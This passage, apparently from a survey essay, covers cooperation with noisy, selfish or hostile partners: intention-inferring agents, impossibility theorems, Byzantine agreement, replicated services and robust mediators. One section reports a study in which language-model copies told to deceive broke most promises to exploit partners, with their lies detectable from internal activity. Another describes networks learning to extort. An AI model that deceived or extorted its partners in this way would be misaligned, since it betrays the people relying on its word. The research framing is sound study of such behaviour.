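Mahadew and Shock found that the agents can still tell noise from hostility when there is more noise, so confusing the two is not the explanation. Under the formula, agents excuse up to two defections in five rounds at all three noise levels. Even at 15 per cent noise, a partner who means to cooperate throughout stays within that limit 97.3 per cent of the time, and one who means to defect throughout does so only 2.7 per cent of the time.

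As noise increases, the partner can be expected to go on cooperating for less time. By round 500, *p* was 0.954 at a noise level of 5 per cent, 0.907 at 10 per cent and 0.761 at 15 per cent. The probability that Ben means to cooperate for five rounds in a row is *p*⁵, which is 79, 61 and 26 per cent at those three noise levels. At 15 per cent noise, Ana is therefore right to expect that Ben will mean to defect at least once in the next five rounds.

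Ben has become less reliable because he is making the same inferences about Ana. Suppose a cluster of accidents convinces her that he has turned hostile, so she defects on purpose. Ben correctly infers that she means it and retaliates, and she correctly infers that he means it too. These real defections enter the record each keeps of the other, which lowers *p* and makes the next accident harder to excuse. The first inference was a mistake, but most of the later ones are accurate. An agent playing tit for tat cannot be drawn into this process, because it keeps no record and returns to cooperation as soon as Ana does.

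Learning faster makes the problem worse when two of these agents play each other. In the games that Mahadew and Shock used to choose settings, two agents that updated their records every 50 rounds both cooperated in 82 per cent of rounds at ε = 0.05. When they updated every five rounds, both cooperated in only 16 per cent, because a short run of bad luck could change their assessments of each other before better evidence arrived. Frequent updates did no harm against tit for tat. Mahadew and Shock therefore used different settings for the two partners, which an agent could not do with an unfamiliar partner.

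The collapse also depends on what the agents believe at the start. At a noise level of 15 per cent, two agents that began by expecting each other to reciprocate both cooperated in 71 per cent of rounds, while two that began by expecting defection did so in only 14 per cent. The higher figure is close to the maximum, because at that noise level even two players who always meant to cooperate would both be seen to do so in only 72 per cent of rounds. These results suggest that mutual inference, to which Mahadew and Shock attribute the collapse, is dangerous mainly when the agents start without trust. A designer could build in that initial trust, provided that the partners are trustworthy.

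### What the agent needs to know

Mahadew and Shock gave the true noise level to their agent but not to the baseline, which makes it hard to tell how much of the agent's advantage comes from modelling intentions. They argue that the baseline could not have used the noise level, because it does not represent intentions separately from moves. But they also mention that a baseline whose starting beliefs allow for noise recovers much of the advantage, though its learning is then biased. They leave a full comparison to future work.

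An agent that assumes the wrong noise level would misjudge its partner. Mahadew and Shock suggest that a later version could estimate the noise level while it learns about the partner. This would be difficult if the partner could choose to defect at a rate that looks like noise.

The advantage of inferring intentions also largely disappeared in the Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Mutual cooperation gives each player the highest payoff, so neither gains by exploiting the other, and it matters less whether a failure to cooperate was deliberate. The sharp collapse also disappeared.

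*Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent for a much wider range of games. This agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, infers what its partner values instead of what a particular move meant. It picks the action that maximizes its own payoff plus its partner's payoff multiplied by the probability that the partner is also a Bayesian Reciprocator. Since this calculation needs only payoffs, the agent can play games with any number of actions, including games it has never encountered.

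In simulated evolution, cooperation among simple strategies such as win-stay lose-shift broke down once execution errors exceeded 10 per cent, while the Bayesian Reciprocator still prevailed at two to three times that rate. It was much more sensitive to perception errors. When players met only once and judged each other by reputation, selfish players took over once 7.5 per cent of observations were wrong. The agent assumes that everyone who watched an event saw the same thing, and contrite tit for tat fails for a similar reason. The Bayesian Reciprocator also has to start with a list of the types of partner it might meet. The main simulations included selfish and altruistic players but none that wanted to cause harm, so the results provide little evidence about saboteurs.

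An agent can also learn to make such inferences without a designer writing them into its model. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma. Each network played half its games against another learner and half against a simple strategy chosen at random, without knowing which it faced. The networks learned to identify a partner during the game, adapt to it, and cooperate with other learners. When the researchers told the networks who their partner was, or trained them only against another learner, the networks ended up defecting against each other.

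The same adaptability made the networks exploitable. Weis and colleagues froze a network that had learned to adapt and trained a new one against it. The new network learned to extort the first, making it cooperate on unequal terms. When two extorters played each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. The setup had no flipped moves, so it doesn't show whether this would still happen with noise.

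### Asking the partner

Ana could save herself some of this work by asking Ben what he meant. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, let copies of a small language model exchange messages during 30-round prisoner's dilemmas in which noise flipped 10 per cent of moves. They told some copies to maximise their payoff, some to be benevolent and some to deceive. When the payoff-maximising copies could talk, their chance of returning to cooperation after mutual defection rose from 9 to 22 per cent.

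The deceptive copies used the same channel to excuse their defections, and broke 84 per cent of their promises to cooperate. This gained them little in the prisoner's dilemma, because their partners stopped cooperating. It worked well in a four-player game in which everyone shared a resource that some had to maintain. A single deceiver among three benevolent players averaged 3.76 points a round without messages and 7.13 with them. The others could not withhold the shared resource from the deceiver alone, so punishing it would have meant punishing each other too.

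Tirapongprasert and colleagues also tried to distinguish deliberate lies from accidents in rounds where a deceiver had promised to cooperate and then defected. The model's private reasoning did not help, but its internal activity separated the two perfectly, although only 25 of the 1,261 cases were accidents. Somebody who runs both agents could use such a test, but Ana could not, because she sees only Ben's moves and messages.

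### No algorithm can learn to cooperate with everyone

Mahadew and Shock's agent assumes that Ben responds to each situation in a fixed way, which is true of tit for tat but not of a partner that is also learning. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* that no algorithm that drops this assumption can be guaranteed to work with every partner, even if the partner always forgives.

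The proof uses a game with no noise and no temptation to defect. Ana and Ben play infinitely many rounds, and in each round both choose one of *N* actions. Ana scores 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. She knows the payoffs but not Ben's strategy. To succeed, she must average at least as much in the long run as she could have by repeating any single action from the start.

If Ben can permanently refuse to cooperate after a wrong move, Ana may fail at once. One possible Ben will match her only if she has only ever played action 1, and another only if she has only ever played action 2, so her first move ends any chance of cooperating with at least one of them. Loftin and Oliehoek therefore restrict Ben to strategies they call open-ended, under which no early mistake can do lasting damage. Whatever has happened before, if Ana starts repeating an action and never stops, her long-run average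 reward must be the same as if she had repeated it from the beginning.

Even then, for any algorithm that Ana uses and any *N* of at least 3, there is an open-ended Ben who makes her average fall short of the best action's by at least

½[(*N* − 2)/*N* − *δ*]²,

where *δ* can be as small as one likes. With ten actions the shortfall is about 0.32 points a round, and it approaches one half as the number of actions grows.

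The proof depends on how long Ana keeps trying an action. If her algorithm eventually settles on one, Ben plays at random until she has almost certainly settled, then rewards only the action she was least likely to choose. He answers all others at random, so she averages 1/*N* when she could have averaged 1. If she never stops exploring, Ben predicts how long she will stay with her current action and plays at random until after that time. He would then start to match her, but she has almost always moved on, even though any action would have paid off if she had kept to it. If chance determines whether her algorithm settles or keeps exploring, one of these two strategies still defeats it, but the guaranteed loss is smaller.

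This Ben has to know Ana's algorithm completely, and Loftin and Oliehoek place no requirement on his own payoffs. He forgives everything, but behaves much like a saboteur who wants to look cooperative. A computer could defeat most published algorithms, which either always settle or always explore. For some algorithms that may do either, however, no computer could carry out Ben's strategy, so it remains an open question whether a computable algorithm could learn to cooperate with every computable open-ended partner.

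The theorem does not rule out algorithms that make some assumption about the partner. If Ben's response to a repeated action always becomes clear within a fixed time, existing algorithms can guarantee that Ana does as well as the best action. But many ordinary learners do not meet this condition. For instance, if Ben responds to the average of all Ana's past moves, he takes longer to notice a change the longer they have been playing.

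*On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) assumes instead that the partners belong to a group of competent learners who do well with one another. This assumption alone does not ensure that a newcomer can cooperate with them, because the group may begin every game with an arbitrary handshake, as the colluding teams did in 2005. But if Ana can first study records of members playing each other, she can imitate them for an opening phase and then commit to a strategy to which a competent learner's best response is to cooperate. The number of records she needs grows exponentially with the length of the opening phase, but not with the length of the whole game. This guarantee is weak in the prisoner's dilemma, because the paper measures success against the best equilibrium of a single round, which is mutual defection.

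## The Byzantine generals: outvoting members that may lie

When Ana dealt only with Ben, she had to judge what he meant. A larger group can sometimes avoid that judgment. If enough members are honest, they can agree on one course of action and outvote the rest without finding out who is lying or why.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) presented this computing problem as a story about an army. Lamport later explained that the undue attention given to Edsger Dijkstra's puzzle about philosophers at a dinner table had taught him that an important problem needs a story. His generals were Albanian until Jack Goldberg pointed out that Albanians might object. A reliable machine can compare the results of several processors, but a broken component may send different values to different processors.

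### Three generals and one traitor

Several generals have surrounded a city. They communicate only by messenger and must all attack or all retreat, but some may be traitors who tell different generals different things. If everyone announced an opinion and followed the majority, a traitor could say "attack" to some and "retreat" to others, and the loyal generals would count different votes. Lamport and colleagues therefore start with a smaller task, in which one general, the commander, sends an order to the others, the lieutenants. A solution must meet two conditions:

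1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order that the commander sent.

The generals can then take turns as commander to announce their opinions. All loyal generals end up with the same list, so they find the same majority. A few traitors can still tip the vote if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, but Lamport and colleagues remark that in that case "neither decision could be called bad".

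Suppose Ana is the commander and Ben and Carla are her lieutenants. Ana is loyal and orders both to attack, but Carla is a traitor and tells Ben that her order was to retreat. By the second condition, Ben must attack. Now suppose Ana is the traitor. She orders Ben to attack and Carla to retreat, and Carla truthfully tells Ben what she heard. Ben has received the same messages as before, so he must attack again. By the same reasoning, Carla must obey the order Ana gave her and retreat. The two loyal lieutenants have acted differently, which breaks the first condition. Asking more questions will not help Ben if the traitor's answers stay consistent.

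Lamport and colleagues warned against trusting such an informal argument, because they had seen equally plausible proofs of false results. They had published a rigorous proof in 1980. They also showed that requiring only approximate agreement does not help, since three generals with one traitor among them cannot even guarantee that loyal lieutenants will attack within ten minutes of each other.

### Four generals and one traitor

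A fourth general, Dev, makes the problem solvable. The protocol has three steps:

1. Ana sends her order to Ben, Carla and Dev.
2. Each lieutenant tells the other two what order he or she received.
3. Each lieutenant now has three reports and obeys the majority. A missing report counts as "retreat".

The table shows what the loyal lieutenants hear in two cases, with the sender of each report in brackets.

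| | Ben | Carla | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana orders an attack, Dev is the traitor | attack (Ana), attack (Carla), retreat (Dev) | attack (Ana), attack (Ben), retreat (Dev) | |
| Ana is the traitor | attack (Ana), retreat (Carla), attack (Dev) | retreat (Ana), attack (Ben), attack (Dev) | attack (Ana), attack (Ben), retreat (Carla) |

In the first case, Dev controls only one report in three, so Ben and Carla obey Ana. In the second, Ana can send any orders she likes, but the lieutenants pass them on honestly, so they all end up with the same three reports.

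Ben still can't tell who lied. In the first case, Dev may have invented the order to retreat, or Ana may have sent it to him. But Ben doesn't need to decide which, whereas the noise filter and the agents that infer intentions had to make such judgements, and a saboteur could exploit their mistakes.

Two traitors would defeat the protocol. If Carla and Dev both lied about an order to attack, Ben would hear "attack" once and "retreat" twice, so he would disobey a loyal commander.

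### The general bound and the effect of signatures

With unsigned messages, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 generals to cope with *f* traitors. Suppose that six generals had a protocol that could cope with two traitors. Ana, Ben and Carla could then each play two of the six. One traitor among the three would control only two of the six parts, so the protocol would still work. Three generals would then have coped with one traitor, which is impossible. The same argument rules out any group of three or more with at most 3*f* members.

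Lamport and colleagues also proved that 3*f* + 1 generals are enough to tolerate *f* traitors. In their protocol, each lieutenant passes on the order by acting as commander in a smaller version of the same protocol, designed for one fewer traitor. The number of messages grows quickly, from 9 for one traitor among four generals to 156 for two among seven and 3,609 for three among ten, although the generals can combine many of them.

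Signatures make the problem easier. If nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or change a signed message without being detected, Carla can no longer invent an order from Ana. If Ana sends Ben a signed order to attack and Carla a signed order to retreat, they can compare orders and see that Ana is the traitor. Both then take an action fixed in advance, such as retreating. Three generals can now cope with one traitor, and a longer version of the protocol works for any number of traitors.

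Signatures also help against a malicious third party. Without them, the generals have to assume that messages arrive unchanged and that the receiver knows who sent them. Lamport and colleagues count a failed line between two processors as a failure of one of the processors, so an intruder's tampering with a line counts toward the *f* failures the generals can tolerate. With signatures, the intruder can block a loyal general's message but not forge one. The loyal generals can still agree as long as messages can travel between them through other loyal generals.

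### Replication as a wrapper

Schneider (1990), in *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*, explained how agreement of this kind can protect almost any computer service. The service must be deterministic, meaning that its answers depend only on the requests it has received and their order. Its operator runs several copies on separate computers, starts them in the same state and gives them the same requests in the same order. All honest copies then give the same answers, and the user accepts the answer that enough copies give. The method is a wrapper around the original program, which controls the order of the requests going in and replaces a single copy's answer with the group's. Schneider had not yet come across an application that did not fit this form.

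The order of requests matters even if every copy is honest. Suppose Ana and Ben both ask a booking service for the last free room. Copies that receive Ana's request first will give her the room, while the others will give it to Ben. The copies therefore have to agree on the order before they answer.

Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, designed a method that does this over an unreliable network such as the internet. In outline, with 3*f* + 1 copies, it works as follows:

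1. The user sends a request to one copy, the primary. The primary gives the request a number in the queue and announces it to the other copies.
2. The copies tell one another which request they have accepted under that number. A copy continues once 2*f* + 1 copies support the same request.
3. The copies announce that they have reached this point. After 2*f* + 1 such announcements, and once it has dealt with all earlier requests, a copy carries out the request.
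4. Each copy replies to the user, who accepts an answer after *f* + 1 copies have given it. At least one of those copies must be honest.

With four copies and one traitor, steps 2 and 3 need three copies and step 4 needs two. A dishonest primary might try to give two requests the same number, but each would need the support of three copies. Any two groups of three out of four share at least two members, so at least one honest copy would have to support both requests, which honest copies never do. If the primary stalls, the other copies replace it, and step 3 ensures that the agreed order survives the change.

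Castro and Liskov use signatures and still need 3*f* + 1 copies, because on the internet nobody can distinguish a slow copy from a dead one. With *n* copies, the system must be able to continue after *n* − *f* replies, since the other *f* copies may never reply. But the silent copies may be honest but slow, while *f* of those that replied may be lying. The honest replies outnumber the false ones only if *n* − 2*f* is greater than *f*, so *n* must be greater than 3*f*.

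They used the method to build a file system that took only 3 per cent longer than a standard one to complete a software development workload. That figure understates the slowdown from replication a little, because the standard system spent time writing to disk, which the replicated one could avoid. The replicated system took 26 per cent longer than an unreplicated version of itself that also skipped those writes. Many later protocols descend from this one, including some for blockchains, according to muratbuffalo's *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), a blog post about the paper.

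As long as no more than *f* copies are bad, users get the answers one correct machine would have given, even if the bad copies lie, work together and know the protocol in detail. Replication therefore withstands a saboteur who knows how it works, which the noise filter did not. No other remedy so far does as much against hostile members, and replication also works without information about the noise level or the saboteur's aims.

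Voting among copies does not protect secrets, because one bad copy can leak whatever it stores. It also does not protect against bad requests. If a user with permission to edit a shared file fills it with nonsense, all the correct copies will store the nonsense. Castro and Liskov limit this damage by controlling what each user may do, and Schneider suggests building checks into the service.

### What the guarantee assumes

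The operator has to choose *f* in advance. If two of four copies are hostile, they can send the user the same false answer, and the user will accept it. Schneider notes that designers usually base *f* on component failure rates, but these are a poor guide to how many copies a saboteur will take over. Replacing bad copies with repaired ones lets the system survive any number of faults over its lifetime, as long as no more than *f* copies are faulty at once. But the group can also remove the wrong copy. Castro and Liskov describe an attack on earlier systems in which the attacker slows down honest copies until the group expels them as faulty. Their own method does not need to expel copies.

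Honest copies must also give identical answers, which rules out programs that use random numbers or read their own clocks, unless the copies first agree on the value to use. Language models pose the same problem, since two honest ones may word the same answer differently. For measurements, Schneider suggests taking the median of 2*f* + 1 readings. If two honest thermometers read 20 and 21 degrees and a faulty one reads 500, the median is 21. A faulty reading can be the median only if it lies between two honest ones.

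The honest members must also do what the protocol requires, even when it takes effort or leads to a decision they dislike. Lamport and colleagues assume that loyal generals will do so. Members who follow their own interests may not, and if more than *f* of them deviate from the protocol, the guarantee fails even without a saboteur.

### Mistakes that copies share

Voting also depends on the copies not failing together. Suppose three copies answer a yes-or-no question, each is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. With an error rate of *p*, the majority is wrong with probability

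3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

The first term is the probability that exactly two copies are wrong, and the second is the probability that all three are. At *p* = 0.1 they come to 0.027 and 0.001, so the majority is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. If the copies always err together, the majority is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and adding more copies does not reduce this.

Partly shared errors give a result in between. If a common cause makes all three copies wrong 5 per cent of the time, and independent mistakes raise each copy's error rate to 10 per cent, the majority is wrong about 5.8 per cent of the time. Adding copies can bring that down towards 5 per cent but no lower. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, use the general form of the formula to predict the reliability of a commercial voting system, and say that it assumes independent errors.

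Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. Each program passed 200 tests and then ran on a million random inputs. Every program was right more than 99 per cent of the time. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed together. Four programmers had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's rounding.

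Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using 48 programs that AI coding agents had written in three languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs contained the same mistake in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. They calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. Using a different language or a different company's agent did not eliminate the shared failures.

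Voting still helped. Single programs failed 387 times on average, while groups of three voting by majority averaged 131 failures. One program, which failed 10,469 times, accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and two better programs could easily outvote it. The shared mistakes were harder to remove, and the worst groups still failed 419 times. About 68 per cent of the groups never failed, compared with 56 per cent of the single programs. The experiment therefore supports voting mainly as protection against an unusually bad copy.

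Hostile members make shared weaknesses more dangerous, because an attacker who finds a way into one copy can use it on every copy with the same flaw. Castro and Liskov recommend giving each copy different software and a different operating system, password and administrator. The copies must therefore give the same answers but have different weaknesses, which is hard if their programmers all make the same mistakes.

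### Partners with no correct answer in common

A vote can find the correct answer only if there is one and most voters are trying to give it. Copies of a booking service meet this condition because the program and the order of requests determine the answer. The generals meet it in a weaker sense. In the version of the problem in *Computer Science and Game Theory* (Halpern, 2008), the generals' initial preferences determine the decision only if all the generals are honest and want the same thing. Otherwise, any decision is acceptable as long as all the honest generals make it. This suits an army that cares more about acting together than about which plan it follows.

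Two partners who want different things have another problem. In the Battle of the Sexes, the husband votes for football and the wife for opera, and neither is lying or mistaken. An agreement protocol could help them spend the evening together, but neither choice is the correct one, so a third voter would only decide which of them got their way.

In the prisoner's dilemma, even if Ana and Ben agree to cooperate, each still gains by defecting. If Ben defects, he is pursuing his own interest, and no honest majority can overrule him. Lamport and colleagues note that their problem is trivial for two generals, because a lone lieutenant can obey the commander and has nobody else to agree with.

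With four copies of her own program, Ana could still outvote one that had broken down or that an intruder controlled, which would prevent some execution errors. But the copies would not help her understand Ben. If all four checked the same empty inbox, they would agree that he had not replied, even if the spam filter had hidden his message.

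## Cooperation that survives both selfish groups and saboteurs

Byzantine agreement depends on honest members who follow the protocol even when doing so is against their interests. Processors do this because someone programmed them to, but people need a reason, as Eliaz (2002) points out in *Fault Tolerant Implementation*. Standard game theory offers ways to give people a reason, but it usually assumes that every player pursues a known payoff, so it leaves out players who are confused, broken or spiteful.

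In *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (2006), Abraham, Dolev and colleagues looked for arrangements that withstand up to *k* members who collude for gain and, at the same time, up to *t* members who may do anything. The *t* members can be faulty or hostile, or they can just have unusual preferences, like users of file-sharing networks who give files away even though it puts them at some disadvantage.

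### No profit for groups, no harm to the rest

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but two players may still gain by changing together. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) describes a game in which each player picks 0 or 1. If all pick 0, each gets 1 point. If exactly two pick 1, those two get 2 points each and the others get nothing. Otherwise everyone gets nothing. Everyone picking 0 is a Nash equilibrium, but any two players can gain by switching to 1 together.

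An arrangement is *k*-resilient if no group of up to *k* players can profit by departing from it. Write σ for the arrangement, τ for what the departing players do instead, and *u*<sub>i</sub> for player *i*'s expected payoff. Then no group *K* of that size may have a τ with

*u*<sub>i</sub>(σ<sub>−K</sub>, τ<sub>K</sub>) > *u*<sub>i</sub>(σ) for every *i* in *K*,

where σ<sub>−K</sub> means that everyone outside *K* keeps to the arrangement. A Nash equilibrium is the case *k* = 1. A stricter version rules out departures from which even one member of the group would gain. It covers a member who has bribed, threatened or hijacked the others.

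Resilience says nothing about the players who stay loyal. In another of Halpern's games, a group sits at a bargaining table. If everyone stays, each gets 2 points. If anyone leaves, the leavers get 1 and those who stay get 0. No group of any size gains by leaving, yet one person who walks out costs the rest everything. An arrangement is *t*-immune if this cannot happen. For every group *T* of up to *t* players and everything they might do,

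*u*<sub>i</sub>(σ<sub>−T</sub>, τ<sub>T</sub>) ≥ *u*<sub>i</sub>(σ) for every *i* outside *T*.

An equilibrium is (*k*, *t*)-robust if it is *t*-immune and no group of *k* players can profit by departing from it, whatever *t* other players do. A Nash equilibrium is (1, 0)-robust.

The definition also lets conspirators talk to each other. Suppose Carla gets 1 point for passing, 5 for correctly guessing whether Ana holds a 0 or a 1, and −5 for guessing wrongly. On her own, she does better to pass, because a blind guess earns 0 points on average. If Ana can tell her the answer, Carla does better to guess, because she then earns 5. An equilibrium that looks safe when conspirators can only agree on a plan beforehand may therefore fail once they can share what they know.

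Eliaz had considered a planner who sends everyone the rules of a game and a suggested action. Up to *t* of the *n* players may misread the message, ignore it or work against it, and nobody knows which ones. In Eliaz's equilibrium, each of the other players does best by following the suggestion, whatever the faulty players do. With *t* = 0, this is a Nash equilibrium. With *t* = *n* − 1, each player needs an action that is best whatever anyone else does. Eliaz proved that if there are at least three players and they know one another's preferences, a planner can achieve any goal that meets two technical conditions, as long as *t* is less than *n*/2 − 1. For example, a group of ten could include up to three faulty players.

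This protects the planner's goal, because the outcome must remain one the planner would accept, but it does not protect each player's payoff. Suppose Ana gets the most work done by going to the office whatever Ben does, but Ben can set off the fire alarm and make everybody lose the morning's work. Going to the office satisfies Eliaz's equilibrium condition, but it is not 1-immune.

### Doing without a trusted mediator

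Many games have no (*k*, *t*)-robust equilibrium, but Halpern notes that one can exist if the players have a mediator, a trusted party that collects private information from them and recommends actions. A mediator makes the Byzantine generals' problem trivial, because the commander can tell the mediator the order and the mediator can pass it on to everyone.

Companies can hire an auditing firm for this role, but groups that form and dissolve quickly on the internet may have neither the time nor anyone they all trust. Abraham and colleagues therefore asked when the players can get the same result just by talking among themselves. Game theorists call this cheap talk because the messages don't directly affect payoffs or commit anyone to an action.

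The main tool is secret sharing. To share the secret 7, a designer can draw a line that has height 7 at position 0 and rises by 3 at each step. Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev receive the line's heights at positions 1 to 4 as their shares, which are 10, 13, 16 and 19. One share is consistent with any secret, but any two determine the line and so reveal the 7. (Real schemes use a finite set of numbers, so that a single share reveals nothing.) With more complicated curves, the designer can require any number *m* of shares. To replace a mediator, the players split their private information into shares, calculate the recommendations from the shares, and then pool their shares of the result.

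A selfish player may refuse to contribute to that last step. Suppose all the shares are necessary, and Ana gets 3 points if everyone learns the result, 1 if nobody does and 5 if she alone does. She does best if she receives the others' shares and withholds her own. Abraham and colleagues prevent this by repeating the step. Each time, the shares encode the real result with probability α and a blank otherwise, and nobody can tell which until the players have pooled them. If Ana withholds her share in a blank round, the others stop and nobody learns anything. She therefore averages 5α + (1 − α) points by withholding, which is no better than the 3 she gets by cooperating as long as α is at most one half.

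If α is low enough, this deters any selfish coalition smaller than the whole group. It does not stop a saboteur, who can refuse to send a share and leave everyone else without the result.

### How many players it takes

For the scheme to withstand saboteurs as well, the number of shares needed, *m*, must be more than *k* + *t*, or the deviating players could pool their shares and read everyone's secrets. It must also be low enough for the honest players to find the right curve when up to *k* + *t* shares are false. The right curve passes through all *n* − *k* − *t* honest shares, while a wrong curve can pass through at most *m* − 1 of them, plus all the false ones. The right curve is therefore sure to fit more shares only if *m* is at most *n* − 2(*k* + *t*). Both limits can hold only if *n* > 3*k* + 3*t*. In the example with the line, if Dev falsely reports 20, the other three shares still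 line up and his does not.

Fewer players are needed if they can punish cheats. A selfish player won't send a false share if the others can detect it and he expects the punishment to leave him worse off, so they don't need to be able to correct his shares. Punishment doesn't deter a saboteur, so the others must still be able to correct any false shares he sends. This raises the upper limit on *m* to *n* − *k* − 2*t*, and the requirement becomes *n* > 2*k* + 3*t*.

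*Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2008) gives a full set of thresholds. The table applies them to ten players, of whom two may collude for gain and two may do anything.

| The number of players must exceed | With *k* = *t* = 2 | Do ten players suffice? | What else the players need | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3*k* + 3*t* | 12 | no | nothing | exact |
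| 2*k* + 3*t* | 10 | no | known payoffs and a punishment | exact |
| *k* + 3*t* | 8 | yes | cryptography | approximate |
| 2*k* + 2*t* | 8 | yes | a way to broadcast | approximate |
| *k* + *t* | 4 | yes | cryptography and a public-key infrastructure | approximate |

The first threshold is the generals' 3*f* + 1 bound with *f* = *k* + *t*, so every selfish player counts as a traitor. When *k* + *t* = 4, the bound requires 13 players, three more than a group of ten has. If there are enough players, they need no punishment and do not have to know one another's payoffs, and the talk ends within a fixed number of rounds.

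The second threshold requires more than ten players, so they fall one short. With an eleventh player, they could reproduce the mediator exactly, provided they know the payoffs and have a suitable punishment. The punishment must leave everyone worse off than the original arrangement would, even if up to *k* + *t* players refuse to take part in it, and not every game has such a punishment. In general, the talk also cannot have a fixed last round, because the threat of punishment would at some point stop working. In the secret-sharing example, Ana could safely withhold her share in a round she knew to be the real one. The average number of rounds is still finite.

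Ten players therefore meet only the third of these three main thresholds, *n* > *k* + 3*t*. The result for that threshold assumes that nobody has enough computing power to break the cryptography, and it still allows colluders to gain up to some small amount ε by cheating. Abraham and colleagues suggested in 2006 that selfish players may not bother to work out how to get so small a gain. Saboteurs, however, might put a great deal of effort into breaking the cryptography, and Abraham and colleagues say that they can typically guarantee nothing if someone succeeds.

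The other approximate thresholds depend on equipment. A broadcast channel lets everyone know that all players received the same message, so a traitor can't tell different players different things. A public-key infrastructure lets each player know which digital signature belongs to whom. With signatures, ten players could tolerate up to nine deviating members in total, much as signatures let the generals cope with any number of traitors. But the players have to trust whoever set up the infrastructure. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their results replace trust in the mediator with trust in something else. They also assume that no third party can read or alter messages between two players.

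Ten players would meet all five thresholds if they had to tolerate two selfish players and one saboteur, or one selfish player and two saboteurs, because 3*k* + 3*t* would then be 9. Someone has to choose *k* and *t* in advance, as with *f* in a replicated service, and the group can lose its guarantee if the choice is wrong. Abraham and colleagues proved only that, below each threshold, there is at least one mediated arrangement that talk cannot reproduce, so talk may still reproduce many others.

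### When messages can be late

The thresholds in the table assume that all players move in step, so everyone knows when a message is overdue. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2018) dropped this assumption in *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk*. Every message still arrives eventually, but an adversary decides when. Players must therefore be able to finish without waiting to hear from everyone, as in Castro and Liskov's system.

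The exact result without punishment now needs *n* > 4*k* + 4*t*, or at least 17 players when *k* = *t* = 2. In *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems*, Geffner and Halpern (2021) proved that this bound cannot be lowered in general. An approximate result needs *n* > 3*k* + 3*t*, or 13 players. If the players know the payoffs and have a punishment, the exact result needs *n* > 3*k* + 4*t*, or 15 players, and the approximate one needs *n* > 2*k* + 3*t*, or 11. Ten players are too few for any of these conditions. Geffner and Halpern left open whether the exact result with punishment is possible with fewer players.

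Punishment is also harder to carry out. Suppose Ana is waiting for a message that Ben has decided never to send. She can't punish him for silence, because his message may be on its way, but if she waits forever, she never acts. One version of the theory lets each player leave a will with instructions for an executor to carry out if the conversation never ends, and Ana's will tells the executor to punish Ben. In another version, the rules of the game assign a default action to anyone who has not acted, so punishment helps only if that default is the punishment. Abraham and colleagues think this second version fits the generals better, since a general whom a traitor keeps waiting until the battle is over has no later chance to attack.

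### Two partners cannot make cooperation harm-proof

All these theorems start from an arrangement that is already (*k*, *t*)-robust with a mediator, and preserve that robustness when the mediator is removed. The repeated prisoner's dilemma has no such arrangement, so the theorems cannot provide protection there.

Suppose Ana and Ben have any arrangement under which both always cooperate, so each gets 3 points a round. To be 1-immune, the arrangement must still give Ana an average of 3 whatever Ben does. But if Ben defects in every round, Ana gets 0 when she cooperates and 1 when she defects, so she can't average more than 1. If *p* is again the probability of another round, her expected total falls from 3/(1 − *p*) to at most 1/(1 − *p*). No strategy would avoid this loss even if she knew from the start that Ben was hostile, so a better noise filter or a better model of his intentions could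 not remove it.

A mediator doesn't help either, because Ben can ignore its advice. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2023) mentions stronger mediators that play on behalf of anyone who permits it. If Ben refused permission and defected, such a mediator could defect for Ana, but she would still earn only 1 point a round. Constant defection does pass the no-harm test, since a constant defector has no cooperation to lose and nothing Ben does can push her below 1 point a round.

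One response is to use a weaker condition, as *Robust Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2013) does, that lets saboteurs lower the other players' average payoffs by up to *r* points. Without errors, a pair of tit-for-tat players meets this condition with *r* = 2, because a saboteur can push one of them from 3 points a round down to 1. No cooperative strategy can meet it with a smaller *r*. Generous tit for tat with a forgiveness rate of one third needs *r* = 2⅓, so forgiving honest mistakes means losing an extra third of a point a round against the worst partner. Win-stay lose-shift needs *r* = 2½.

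The alternative is to change the payoffs. Suppose Ana and Ben each leave a deposit with someone they trust, who takes 3 points from anyone who defects and gives them to the partner. If Ben defects while Ana cooperates, she now gets 0 + 3 = 3 and he gets 5 − 3 = 2, so his defection doesn't hurt her and leaves him worse off. Ana also does best by cooperating, whatever Ben does, so mutual cooperation is now (1, 1)-robust even in a single round. But the holder of the deposits has to move points around, which is more than a mediator does in these theorems, and has to identify defectors correctly. If a malicious third party made Ana's cooperation look like defection, she would immediately lose 3 points.

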